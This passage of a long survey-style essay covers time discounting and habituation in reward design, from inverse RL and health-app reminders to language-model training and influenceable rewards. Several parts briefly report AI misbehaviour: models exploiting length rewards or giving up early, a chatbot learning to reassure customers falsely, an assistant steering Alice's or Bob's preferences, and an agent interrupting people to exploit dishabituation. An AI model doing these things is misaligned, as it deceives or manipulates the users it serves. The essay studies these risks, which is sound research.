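The result is harder to interpret if the person both discounts and habituates. With γ = 0.9 and a loss of one ninth per repetition, three outcomes in a row are again worth 1, 0.8 and 0.64, because 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. After the gap, the third outcome is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so its value falls even though the person has fully recovered. A rise after the gap therefore rules out discounting alone, but a fall is still compatible with habituation. A value of 0.59 rules out discounting alone only if the discount curve is exponential, since a curve that flattens out could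 pass through 0.8, 0.64 and 0.59.

Tests can separate discounting from habituation by comparing outcomes that have the same delay but different histories. To the same person, an outcome at step 1 is worth 0.9 if it is the first and 0.8 if it follows another at step 0. No discount curve can explain that difference. Having people rate each outcome as it happens also helps, because discounting doesn't affect immediate outcomes.

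### Changing one thing at a time

Four tests follow from this. In the first three, the person judges only the last outcome, and does so at step 0.

| Test | Comparison | Discounting alone predicts | Habituation with recovery alone predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | A single outcome at step 0 or step 5 | Worth less at step 5 | Worth the same |
| Spacing | An outcome at step 5, after one at step 0 or step 4 | Worth the same | Worth less after the one at step 4 |
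| Count | An outcome at step 5, after one at step 4 or four at steps 1 to 4 | Worth the same | Worth less after four |
| Order | Two slices of pizza and a salad, in different orders | Both slices first | Salad between the slices |

A fall in the delay test refutes the claim that the person doesn't discount. A difference in the spacing or count test refutes the claim that discounting explains the whole decline. The count test can also refute particular models of habituation. The hour counter from the pizza example predicts no difference there, because it records only the time since the last slice. (The frequency and count analyses in hormetic alignment vary similar quantities, but inside a model whose settings someone has already chosen.)

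A researcher can keep discounting out of the spacing and count tests by using Puig's method to value the last outcome as the amount of money that would make up for losing it if paid on the same day.

The order test can also reveal other motives. If a slice is worth more than a salad, someone who only discounts wants both slices first, while someone who habituates and recovers wants the salad in between. A person who prefers to start with the salad and finish with both slices fits neither explanation. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) offered people choices between explicit sequences. People didn't simply want the best outcomes first, and they didn't value a sequence as the sum of its parts. They also liked to spread good outcomes over time. That preference could come from habituation with recovery or from liking an even spread for its own sake, so the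 order test is weaker evidence than the spacing test.

Loewenstein and Prelec also note that people may discount an outcome in the usual way when they don't see it as part of a sequence. If a researcher describes one outcome in the delay test and a whole schedule in the order test, they could mistake the effect of this change in framing for an effect of time. Showing a full schedule in every test, with the empty steps marked, avoids this problem.

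### Habituation, fullness or fatigue?

A decline that disappears after a break may have causes other than habituation. *Learning in Plants* points out that researchers must first rule out sensory adaptation and tired muscles. In tests that use food, they must also rule out fullness.

*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) turns ten known features of habituation into predictions about how much an animal will respond for a reward. Two of these predictions help rule out fullness as the reason responding declines. After the decline, a change in the reward should revive responding, and so should an unrelated new stimulus (an effect called *dishabituation*), though neither makes the animal hungrier. Lloyd and colleagues also found that animals respond less and less when the reward is a light coming on, which can't fill them up.

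In a rebounding bandit, satiation fades only with time, apart from random noise, so dishabituation, in which a surprise restores interest, would refute the model if it happened reliably. Another of the ten predictions is that responding will decline faster within a session on the fifth day of testing than on the first. Confirming this would also refute the model, because with fixed rates it predicts the same decline every day if satiation fades overnight.

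Measuring how fast value recovers requires gaps of several lengths, because a single gap shows only whether it recovers. *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* reports such a test in fruit flies, which jump at a smell but stop after repeated exposure. The researchers tested different groups of flies again after 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 60 minutes. The response rose slowly and reached its original level at about 60 minutes. Using a different group for each gap is sensible because every test is also another exposure.

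The flies also took more trials to stop jumping when the smells were further apart. The researchers say this could mean that the flies forgot more between trials or that they were less tired. The spacing test therefore can't separate habituation from fatigue without a dishabituation test.

Recovery may also be incomplete for reasons unrelated to discounting. In the model of *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, one part of the decline fades with time, while another is tied to the setting and returns in that setting. If an outcome is still worth only 0.9 after a long break, the researcher could repeat the test in a new setting before attributing the missing 0.1 to delay. In the model of *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli*, continuing stimulation after habituation slows recovery. Two people with equally low ratings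 may then need breaks of different lengths, so everyone in a gap test should start with the same history of stimulation.

### What choices alone can't reveal

Developers often have records of what people did but no ratings. They can use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer a reward from these records. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even in the standard case, with exponential discounting, behaviour determines the reward only up to a *potential*, a number attached to each state. For example, a designer could add 2 to the reward for every action in some state and subtract 2γ from the reward for reaching that state. The two changes cancel, so the agent behaves as before.

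They cancel only for an agent with that particular γ. Suppose a record shows how often someone chooses an activity over staying at home, which is worth 0. The person gives tomorrow half the weight of today. The observer doesn't know what the activity is like, and considers two possibilities:

| Possible reward | Today | Tomorrow | Value if tomorrow counts 0.5 | Value if tomorrow counts 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
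| Exercise | −1 | +3 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Late night out | +1.5 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The activity is worth 0.5 to the person under both rewards, so both predict the same choices. But a more patient assistant, which weights tomorrow's reward at 0.9 times today's, would recommend the activity under the first reward and advise against it under the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Suppose the observed person and the agent that will use the learned reward weight the next step differently, relative to the current one. Then for any true reward, there is another reward that produces exactly the same behaviour in the person but different behaviour in the agent. If the agent discounts exponentially, the two rewards also have different optimal policies. This holds in every environment where episodes end and a choice can affect the chance of reaching at least one later state.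 If the two discount curves agree on the next step and differ only later, the theorem guarantees the problem in at least one environment, but not in all.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions. The person chooses better actions more often but not always, and plans in a committed, naive or sophisticated way. The learner already has unlimited data and knows the person's discount curve and the rules of the environment, so neither collecting more of the same behaviour nor measuring the person's discount parameter k can solve the problem. Adding a satiation tally to the state doesn't help either if the number of states stays finite.

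The ambiguity also arises when both discount curves are exponential, with γ = 0.5 for the person and 0.9 for the agent. The developer can then avoid it by giving the agent the person's γ. But no single γ matches a hyperbolic curve beyond the first step, and an agent that copies the hyperbolic curve may plan as inconsistently as the gym-goer.

A wrong guess about the person's discounting makes the problem worse. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that for common models of behaviour, even a tiny error in γ can lead to a reward far from the true one. A longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), proves the same. In the example above, a loss of 501 today and a gain of 1,003 tomorrow would also be worth 0.5 to the person. If γ were 0.49 instead of 0.5, the same activity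 would be worth about −9.5. This is a worst case, which a developer can rule out if they know that no activity is worth anything close to 1,000.

### Estimating a discount curve

Economists deal with this ambiguity by looking for something that changes the future without changing the present. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) calls this an *exclusion restriction*. Suppose a sponsor adds a bonus worth 1 tomorrow and nothing else changes. The activity's value rises from 0.5 to 1 under either reward, so the change in how often the person chooses it shows that they give tomorrow's rewards a weight of 0.5. The delay test uses the same principle.

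The bonus reveals the discount but not which reward is right. Postponing the activity's consequences by a day can show which one is. If the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, the weight of the consequences falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Exercise is then worth 0 and the late night 0.83, so the person's choices will differ. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more generally that two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

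Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that each exclusion restriction gives an equation whose only unknown is the discount factor. The equation can have several solutions, so one restriction may leave a short list of candidates. *Present bias*, an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate, adds a second unknown, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) requires at least two restrictions to find both. Habituation can invalidate an exclusion restriction. If the people who get the bonus have also done the activity more often, the activity's value to them today has changed too.

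*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) instead uses how a sophisticated person's choices change over a fixed number of periods. Intuitively, the last period has no future left to discount, so choices there reveal present values, and earlier choices then reveal how much weight the person gives the future. This works only if an option is worth the same in each period. Otherwise, growing boredom could be mistaken for a response to having fewer periods left.

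Schultheis and colleagues estimate a discount curve from the moments when someone switches from one action to another, because the two actions must be equally good at those moments. In the stranger's offer, suppose a person switches from waiting for 1.1 to taking 1 when the smaller payment is five days away and the larger one six. Then 1/(1 + 5k) = 1.1/(1 + 6k), so k = 0.2. For longer sequences of decisions, their algorithm calculates the values of both actions at every recorded switch and adjusts the curve to make the squared differences between them small.

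They tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, a person chooses between spending income and investing it while interest rates vary. In the other, a person moves a point along a line towards a small nearby reward or a larger distant one. They added noise to the switching times and tried a grid of settings for the hyperbolic curve. In both tasks, the settings with the smallest error were close to the true ones. But the algorithm has to be given the reward and a description of how the environment works. If a person stopped spending because they had tired of shopping, and the reward it was given didn't include this, the algorithm would attribute the switch to discounting.

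Observing several people can help when the reward and the discounting are both unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that experts share a reward but have different discount factors. Each extra expert adds more equations than unknowns. In a toy task with two experts, every pair of discount factors tried fitted the behaviour perfectly with some reward, but about 40% of those rewards did badly on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted. The assumption of a shared reward is harder to defend for habituation, since Hartmann's golfers recovered at very different speeds.

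### Why a wrong discount curve can work better

A developer may not need the right discount curve to make good decisions. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) simulates an app that helps people stick to a routine such as physiotherapy. The simulated person discounts hyperbolically and can move towards a goal worth 1 or a distraction worth 0.1 to 0.5, with a small penalty for each step. A reminder from the app makes the person more patient for one step. The app gains 1 if the person reaches the goal, loses 1 if they reach the distraction, and loses 0.1 for each reminder.

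One version of the app treats the person as an exponential discounter with γ = 1/(1 + k). This gives the next step the same weight as hyperbolic discounting does, but gives later steps less. For k = 1, the exponential weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, while the hyperbolic weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The app therefore underestimates how patient people are and sends reminders too readily. Moore and colleagues prove that this version never misses a necessary reminder if moves are predictable, steps carry no penalty, the person doesn't choose randomly and the app assumes that reminders have the greatest possible effect.

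In 1,000 random tasks without most of these simplifications, the apps had to learn how the person's actions led from one state to another. The exponential app earned more than a hyperbolic app that had the true k. With the correct map of the states, the hyperbolic app did as well as an app that had complete information.

The wrong curve can help while the map is still uncertain. Suppose k = 1, the person is one step from a distraction worth 0.3 and four steps from the goal, and steps carry no penalty. In this model a reward one step away keeps its full value, so the goal is worth 1/4 to the person, who heads for the distraction and needs a reminder. If the app's map wrongly puts the goal only three steps away, the app values the goal at 1/3 with the correct curve and sends nothing. With the exponential curve, it values the goal at 1/4 and sends the reminder. If the goal had been three steps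 away, the reminder would have been unnecessary and would have reduced the reward by 0.1. Missing a reminder that would have worked reduces the reward by 2, because a gain of 1 becomes a loss of 1.

The hyperbolic model predicted the person's values more accurately on average but missed more necessary reminders. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed treating two models of a person as equivalent if they lead the AI to the same decisions. By that standard, greater accuracy is useful only where it changes the AI's decisions.

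The apps differed in more than their discount curves. The exponential app assumed that reminders had the greatest possible effect, while the hyperbolic app used their true effect. Both treated their best estimate of the map as correct. A hyperbolic app that sent a reminder whenever it was unsure might do just as well. The bias toward sending reminders also has to be moderate, since an app that always sent them earned little. All the people were simulated, and the study left out preference reversals, so it doesn't show that developers can ignore hyperbolic discounting in general.

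Scarce data can favour a wrong discount factor even when the true curve is exponential. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned rewards from the decisions of an expert with γ = 0.99. In four kinds of grid task, a smaller γ gave the best results, whatever the amount of data. A shorter horizon allows fewer possible policies, which reduces overfitting to a small sample. Their error bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. Another term grows as γ moves away from the true value, so the best choice balances the two. The γ that best predicts someone's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how patient they are.

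### Checks before deployment

A developer can use simulation to check whether a set of tests is informative before recruiting anyone. The developer chooses a discount factor γ and a habituation rate, simulates answers with realistic noise, and checks whether the fitting method recovers the chosen values. The test with three outcomes in a row fails this check because any γ and habituation rate that together reduce the value by a fifth per step give the same answers. It also helps to simulate people from a rival model, such as one with discounting but no habituation. If the method finds habituation in these simulated people, then finding it in real people is weak evidence that they habituate.

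The rebounding model has a similar trap. Suppose someone's true settings are b = 1, λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8 per hour. They rate a first use at 1 and a second use an hour later at 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Settings of λ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5 give the same two ratings, because only the product of λ and ρ matters. The two versions disagree strongly about regular use:

| Hours between uses | Long-run reward per hour, wrong settings | Long-run reward per hour, true settings |
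|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.295 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 0.237 | 0.163 |

Testing the model on new schedules would reveal the mistake. Xu and colleagues chose γ by fitting rewards to 80% of the expert's decisions and testing them on the other 20%. A random split like this is too easy a test of timing because the same gaps appear in both parts. The developer should hold back whole schedules, for example by fitting the model to pairs of uses and then predicting a full day of use every two hours. With the wrong settings, the model will predict that each use will eventually be worth 0.73, but the person will rate it at about 0.11.

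Training an agent on the reward helps find the schedules most worth checking. Among these intervals, an agent with the wrong settings would choose two hours, which gives the person about a third of what they could get from waiting four. People can then rate the schedule the agent chooses, since an agent that maximises a flawed reward tends to choose schedules that the reward overvalues. In a small task, the developer should also calculate the best possible schedule, because the agent may fail to find it, as happened in Metoyer's reset experiments.

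If a reward model correctly includes dishabituation, an agent could earn more reward by interrupting people with something new whenever they lose interest. The agent would be a nuisance even if all the model's predictions were accurate, so the developer has to check the agent's behaviour as well as the model's fit.

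## Where are timing and repetition already built into AI systems?

Health apps already use rewards of this kind because reminders stop working once people learn to ignore them. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, decides five times a day whether to suggest some activity. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) describe the algorithm they designed for the app's second version and for a 90-day trial with people who have slightly high blood pressure. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps a person takes in the 30 minutes after each decision.

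### A running dosage of suggestions

The algorithm keeps a tally of recent messages, which Liao and colleagues call the *dosage*:

next dosage = ρ · dosage + u

Here u is 1 if the app has sent any message since the last decision and 0 otherwise. With ρ = 0.95, the dosage approaches 20 for someone who gets a message every time. If the messages then stop, it falls to about 15.5 after a day and 3.3 after a week.

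Mintz and colleagues' bandit model has a similar state, but HeartSteps uses the dosage mainly to estimate what a message will cost later:

later cost = γ · [V(no message now) − V(message now)]

V is the discounted reward the algorithm expects from the next decision onwards. To keep this estimate manageable, Liao and colleagues assume that a message affects the future only by raising the dosage. They treat the person's location, the weather and everything else as independent of earlier messages.

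The app sets the probability of sending a suggestion to the chance that its immediate benefit exceeds the later loss, but keeps that probability between 10% and 80%. Suppose the estimated benefit is 0.10 on the logarithmic scale (about 10% more steps), with a standard error of 0.05. With no later loss, the chance would be 98%, so the app would use its upper limit of 80%. A later loss of 0.10 lowers the probability to 50%, and a loss of 0.15 lowers it to 16%.

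The values of ρ and γ came from an earlier HeartSteps study, in which 37 inactive adults received suggestions at random for 42 days. The suggestions became less effective during the study, and also seemed less effective when the recent dosage was high. The decline over time might only mean that the novelty had worn off. The link with dosage is better evidence of habituation, because the dosage can fall again. Liao and colleagues tried several values of ρ, found that the dosage predicted the effect of a suggestion when ρ was fairly large, and chose 0.95.

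They compared six values of γ between 0 and 0.95 in simulations based on the same 37 people, and 0.9 was best in all three splits of the data. With five decisions a day, this gives an effective horizon of two days, while the dosage takes 2.7 days to halve. If the later harm is proportional to the dosage, the algorithm counts only 31% of it, as in a rebounding bandit with the same γ and ρ.

### What happened in the HeartSteps pilot

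In the simulations, the algorithm got a higher reward than a standard bandit algorithm for 29 of the 37 people. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accounting for a suggestion's later drawbacks, because the standard algorithm also lacked a safeguard against errors in predicting how much people walk without a suggestion.

Liao and colleagues also report on the first eight people to use the algorithm in the field. On average, they took 125 more steps in the half-hour after each decision than in their first week, when they only wore a tracker. Seven of the eight walked more. There was no comparison group, so the increase could also come from the rest of the app or the excitement of joining a study.

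Individual participants' records are more informative about habituation. One participant responded strongly to suggestions at first and received many. The estimated benefit began to fall around 10 July, but the probability of sending a suggestion did not drop much until 16 July, about 30 decisions later. Liao and colleagues concluded that the estimate of a suggestion's later negative effect reacted too slowly, and they began revising it. The short horizon may have contributed, since it makes that effect look smaller.

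### A cost for too many brushing reminders

Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, puts the cost of habituation directly into the reward. It decides twice a day, before the usual brushing times, whether to send a prompt. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the reward as

R = Q − C

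Q is the number of seconds of brushing, minus the seconds with too much pressure, up to a maximum of 180. C is the cost of a prompt, which is 0 if the app sends nothing. Otherwise it depends on two averages over the past week's 14 decisions. One is the person's average Q, and the other is the share of decisions at which the app sent a prompt. Both averages give each older decision 13/14 of the weight of the one after it, so ρ is about 0.93. With the values used in the trial, the costs are:

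| Share of recent decisions with a prompt | Average Q of 111 or less | Average Q above 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.8 | 0 | 80 |
| Above 0.8 | 40 | 120 |

After a week without prompts, it takes six prompts in a row to push the share above 0.5 and ten to push it above 0.8. After a week of constant prompts, three days without any bring it back below 0.5.

A penalty of 80 is close to a ban on prompts where it applies. The average Q was about 63 seconds in an earlier study without prompts, so a prompt would have to more than double Q to make up for the penalty. The algorithm softens this effect by fitting a linear formula to the rewards and by always keeping the probability of a prompt between 20% and 80%.

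The designers added this penalty because the algorithm is a bandit that maximises only the immediate reward. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a discount factor of zero. The designers expected 140 noisy decisions per person to be too few for learning how prompts change later behaviour.

### How the designers set the cost

Experts on the team chose the thresholds for the share of prompts, and 111 was the median brushing time in another earlier study. To set the sizes of the penalties, the team simulated trials with people modelled on real brushing records. When a simulated person had received too many prompts, the effect of further prompts fell to 80%, 50% or 0% of its previous size. The effect recovered a week later if the app had sent few enough prompts.

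In the 2022 simulations, a reward without a penalty led to the worst brushing at every level of habituation. This result was almost guaranteed, because the simulated people habituated at exactly the thresholds that triggered the penalty. The simulations show that the penalty helps if the experts are right about when people get tired of prompts, but they don't test that assumption.

The team first planned to set both costs at 100. They then ran a pilot with nine people, who brushed for longer after weeks with more prompts. This suggested that no cost was necessary, but the same data implied that a prompt makes people brush less, which the researchers considered nonsensical. They compromised on 80 and 40, which still did well in simulations. The deployed reward is therefore based mostly on expert judgement, not on a measured rate of habituation.

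### The tooth-brushing trial

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on 79 people who each took part for 70 days between September 2023 and July 2024. A technical fault spoiled the data from seven of them, leaving 72 for analysis.

The researchers checked whether the algorithm had learned when prompts work. For each of 16 situations, they reran the trial 500 times in a simulation where prompts had no benefit in that situation, and compared the results with the real trial. Three cases stand out:

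| Time of day | Recent brushing | Recent prompts | Opened app the day before | What the algorithm learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% of decisions | No | A prompt helps |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% of decisions | Yes | A prompt doesn't help |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% of decisions | No | Seemed to help, but probably chance |

The top two rows fit the idea that people respond better after fewer prompts, but they also differ in time of day, brushing and app use, so they can't show that habituation made the difference.

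The paper leaves the main question, whether prompts improved brushing, to a separate analysis. Even a clear improvement wouldn't show that the cost term helped, because the trial did not compare rewards with and without it. The app downloaded a new schedule of prompts only when the person opened it, so people who had lost interest could keep receiving prompts from an old schedule.

A larger trial is under way. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 participants and a schedule of January 2026 to September 2027. According to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, all participants get standard instruction and feedback for 19 weeks, and one group also gets the app's coaching. The trial can test whether the coaching works as a whole, but again it can't isolate the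 effect of the penalty for repetition.

### Discounting inside a single answer

In language models, time usually means length. A model writes its answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If each token counts as a step and a score R arrives after the last of T tokens, the return at the start of the answer is

γᵀ⁻¹ · R

Length does not affect this return when γ = 1, the usual setting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that when γ is below 1, a correct answer is worth more if it is shorter.

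Suppose a model can answer a question in 500 tokens and be right 60% of the time, or reason for 2,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

| Answer | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens, 60% right | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 tokens, 90% right | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.12 |

The preference switches at a γ of about 0.9997. A change that looks negligible can therefore decide whether training favours accuracy or speed.

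Interest in discounting grew with models that reason at length before they answer. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that such models can write long answers even to "What is 2+3=?", and suggests discounting as a remedy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on mathematics problems with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the models trained with discounting were as accurate as those trained without it (γ = 1) and gave shorter answers.

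This result is less surprising given how the researchers chose γ. For each model and set of problems, they considered only values that matched or beat the accuracy of γ = 1 during training, then picked the one that produced the shortest answers. The experiment shows that a suitable γ exists in these cases, but a developer may need several training runs to find it.

A developer could instead subtract a small amount for every token. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may then learn to give up early. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the 2,000-token answer above is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the model does better by stopping at once with a wrong answer. Discounting never makes an attempt worth less than giving up, because a correct answer always keeps some positive value. But if the necessary reasoning is much longer than the effective horizon, that value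 may be too small for the model to learn from.

### Separate discounts for correctness and repetition

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a different discount factor for each part of the reward. When the reward depended on length, models learned to exploit it, and a penalty for repeating text reduced the problem. The penalty worked best with a low discount factor, while the reward for correctness needed a high one.

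The reason is that γ also determines how much of a reward or penalty each earlier token receives. Suppose a model makes a sound step in its reasoning and starts repeating itself 500 tokens later. With γ = 1, the sound step receives the whole penalty. With γ = 0.99, it receives only 0.7%, and most of the penalty falls on the tokens just before the repetition. The reward for a correct final answer, however, needs to reach the early tokens, because a good early step may have made that answer possible. When the researchers lowered γ too far for the correctness reward, the models abandoned approaches that didn't produce results quickly.

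The discount factors here are tools for learning and don't represent how a reader feels about delay. The repetition penalty doesn't model a reader's habituation either, since it has no rule for when a phrase becomes welcome again.

### Looking ahead over several turns

A reward that scores one reply at a time can discourage useful questions. Suppose someone asks for a wedding speech. A generic draft might score 7 on its own, while a question about the couple scores 2. If conversations that start with the draft score 6 on average and those that start with the question score 8, the question is the better reply.

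*CollabLLM* (2025) trains models on this longer view. Its *multiturn-aware reward* for a reply is

average of R*(whole conversation, given the user's goal) over possible continuations

A program plays the user and generates the continuations, and R* scores each finished conversation. With three continuations per turn, there are 81 possible conversations after four turns and 59,049 after ten. *CollabSciReM* (2026), which applies the same idea to conversations about science, therefore looks at most four turns ahead. Its score for the whole conversation includes penalties for excessive length and poor formatting.

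*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) instead uses learned estimates of how much each turn contributed. In one mathematics tutoring conversation, the model's first reply consistently received the highest reward from training step 20 onwards. The researchers take this as a sign that clearing up ambiguity early is important. Rewards for single tokens varied much more between training steps. One conversation illustrates the method but is weak evidence for a general claim about tutoring.

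Rewards like these could account for habituation within a conversation, but only if the simulated user gets bored as a real one would, instead of enjoying the fifth compliment as much as the first. Four turns are also too few to show what happens when someone returns every day for a month.

### Feedback after the consequences

*RLHS* (2025) changes when the judgement takes place. Suppose a shop's chatbot assures a customer that a television has a feature they need. The customer may rate the chat highly, then discover at home that the feature is missing. A model trained on the immediate rating learns to reassure customers, whether or not its claims are true.

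The method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback, so they don't have to wait for the real one. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, it led to better outcomes for users than immediate feedback did, and users remained highly satisfied.

Hindsight gives the evaluator new information, which a larger γ does not. If the customer doesn't know that the feature is missing, giving more weight to the future can't correct the rating. But the quality of the feedback depends on the quality of the simulated consequence, and the researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over many stages. Simulating the outcome of one purchase also can't show how a customer would feel about the tenth similar recommendation.

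### How patient are trained language models?

The training discount γ applies over the tokens in an answer, so setting it to 1 doesn't make a language model patient about saving money over months or years. Researchers measure a model's time preference by asking it to choose between sooner and later payments.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, closely followed a hyperbolic curve. Larger models' choices tended to fit a hyperbolic curve better and an exponential curve worse. The main analysis left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so it can't show that most models have one.

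*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models chose much less consistently. It varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting, with later payments of about $25, $55 or $85. A consistent discounter should choose to wait more often when the extra payment is larger and less often when the delay is longer, but most models, including several designed to reason before answering, did not show this pattern. The two studies used different models and amounts, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, their differing results are a reason to test whether a model's choices are consistent before estimating its discount rate. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also calls for checking that a fitted curve stays stable across contexts.

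Even consistent choices can be hard to interpret. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, at interest rates from 1% to 20%. Even a perfectly patient user who could earn 6% elsewhere would do better to take $100 now than $105 in a year. A model's choice may therefore reflect its beliefs about interest rates.

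It may also reflect what the model has read about people. In a conversation included in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a sooner payment that shrank from 20 cents to 13. Asked to explain its impatient answers, the model replied that it had estimated how people typically choose. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, but this one plausibly explains why a program with no use for money would prefer to receive it sooner.

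These tests also leave out repetition. A model's answer about $1,000 next month doesn't show whether it would expect a user to enjoy the same joke twice.

### Repetition across conversations

None of the language-model rewards described here tracks repetition across a user's conversations. The repetition penalty applies within one answer, and the look-ahead reward stops at the end of a conversation. Baldo and colleagues' count of "Okay" openings covered many conversations, but not repeated conversations with the same person.

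As with golf, learning such a reward would require dated judgements from the same person after gaps of different lengths, so a developer would have to link each person's conversations. The health apps can count prompts, but for a chatbot the developer would also have to decide what counts as a repeat of, for example, a compliment, a style of joke or a suggestion to take a break.

Ordinary chat logs would be misleading, because people who like jokes ask for more of them. The people who had received the most jokes would then tend to give high ratings, even if everyone gradually got tired of the jokes. HeartSteps and Oralytics reduce this problem by partly randomizing each decision, so similar people receive different numbers of messages. A chatbot developer could do the same with harmless features, such as whether a reply ends with a suggestion for what to ask next.

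People who stop using the chatbot create another gap in the data. If ten people rate a running joke 8 out of 10, and the five who come to hate it leave, the average among those who remain is still 8. The developer would have to ask the people who left why they did, since their reasons may have had nothing to do with the joke.

Once the developer knows how fast the effect fades, the running system no longer needs the old conversations. The developer can instead augment its state with a fading tally for each behaviour and the time each tally was last updated.

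## Which of a person's changing evaluations should the reward follow?

An agent can use a fading tally to estimate how tired someone is of a joke today. The designer still has to decide whether the reward should follow today's opinion, or an earlier or later one.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example with more at stake in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If developers train the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and feel content, an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

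### When the system can change the reward

Carroll and colleagues model such cases as a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. To the usual states, actions and rewards, it adds a variable θ for everything in the person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. An action a can change both the state s and θ:

(next s, next θ) ~ T( · | s, θ, a)

reward = R(s, a, next s), as judged by a person with some chosen θ

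T gives the probability of each result. The designer can score a step with any θ, including one the person no longer has or has never had.

The paper's main example is Bob. If a system shows him conspiracy theories, he becomes a believer by the next step, and if it then does nothing, he goes back to normal. His ratings are:

| Action | Rating by Bob as he is now | Rating by Bob as a believer |
|---|---|---|
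| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer. If he did become one, he would always want to see it, so no policy is best by both standards.

Adding θ to the state leaves open which of the person's evaluations the reward should follow. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a reward is most naturally read as scoring each step by the person's current θ, which is one answer among several. The satiation models described earlier also do this, since they score each slice of pizza as the eater values it at that moment.

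Ordinary satiation may not require choosing between a person's evaluations. Carroll and colleagues doubt that not wanting breakfast straight after breakfast should count as a change in someone's reward function. One check is whether the person's different versions agree on the value of the same outcome after the same history. If a hungry eater accepts that a fifth slice in a row would be worth −2, a single reward that counts the slices already eaten can represent both their hungry and full selves. If they insist on ordering that slice for 8:10 and then refuse it at 8:10, the designer has to choose which evaluation the reward follows.

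### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which of a person's evaluations the reward should follow. The table shows what the best policy under each would do in Bob's case and in two other examples. Derek longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one, and the system can push him into becoming one. In the clickbait example, users enjoy clickbait at first but then lose trust in the recommendations.

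| Objective | Who scores each step | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows news until the last step |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step | Shows news |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Shows clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would be without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Shows clickbait |
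| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how θ develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
| Myopic | The person at that step, with later steps ignored | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Shows clickbait |
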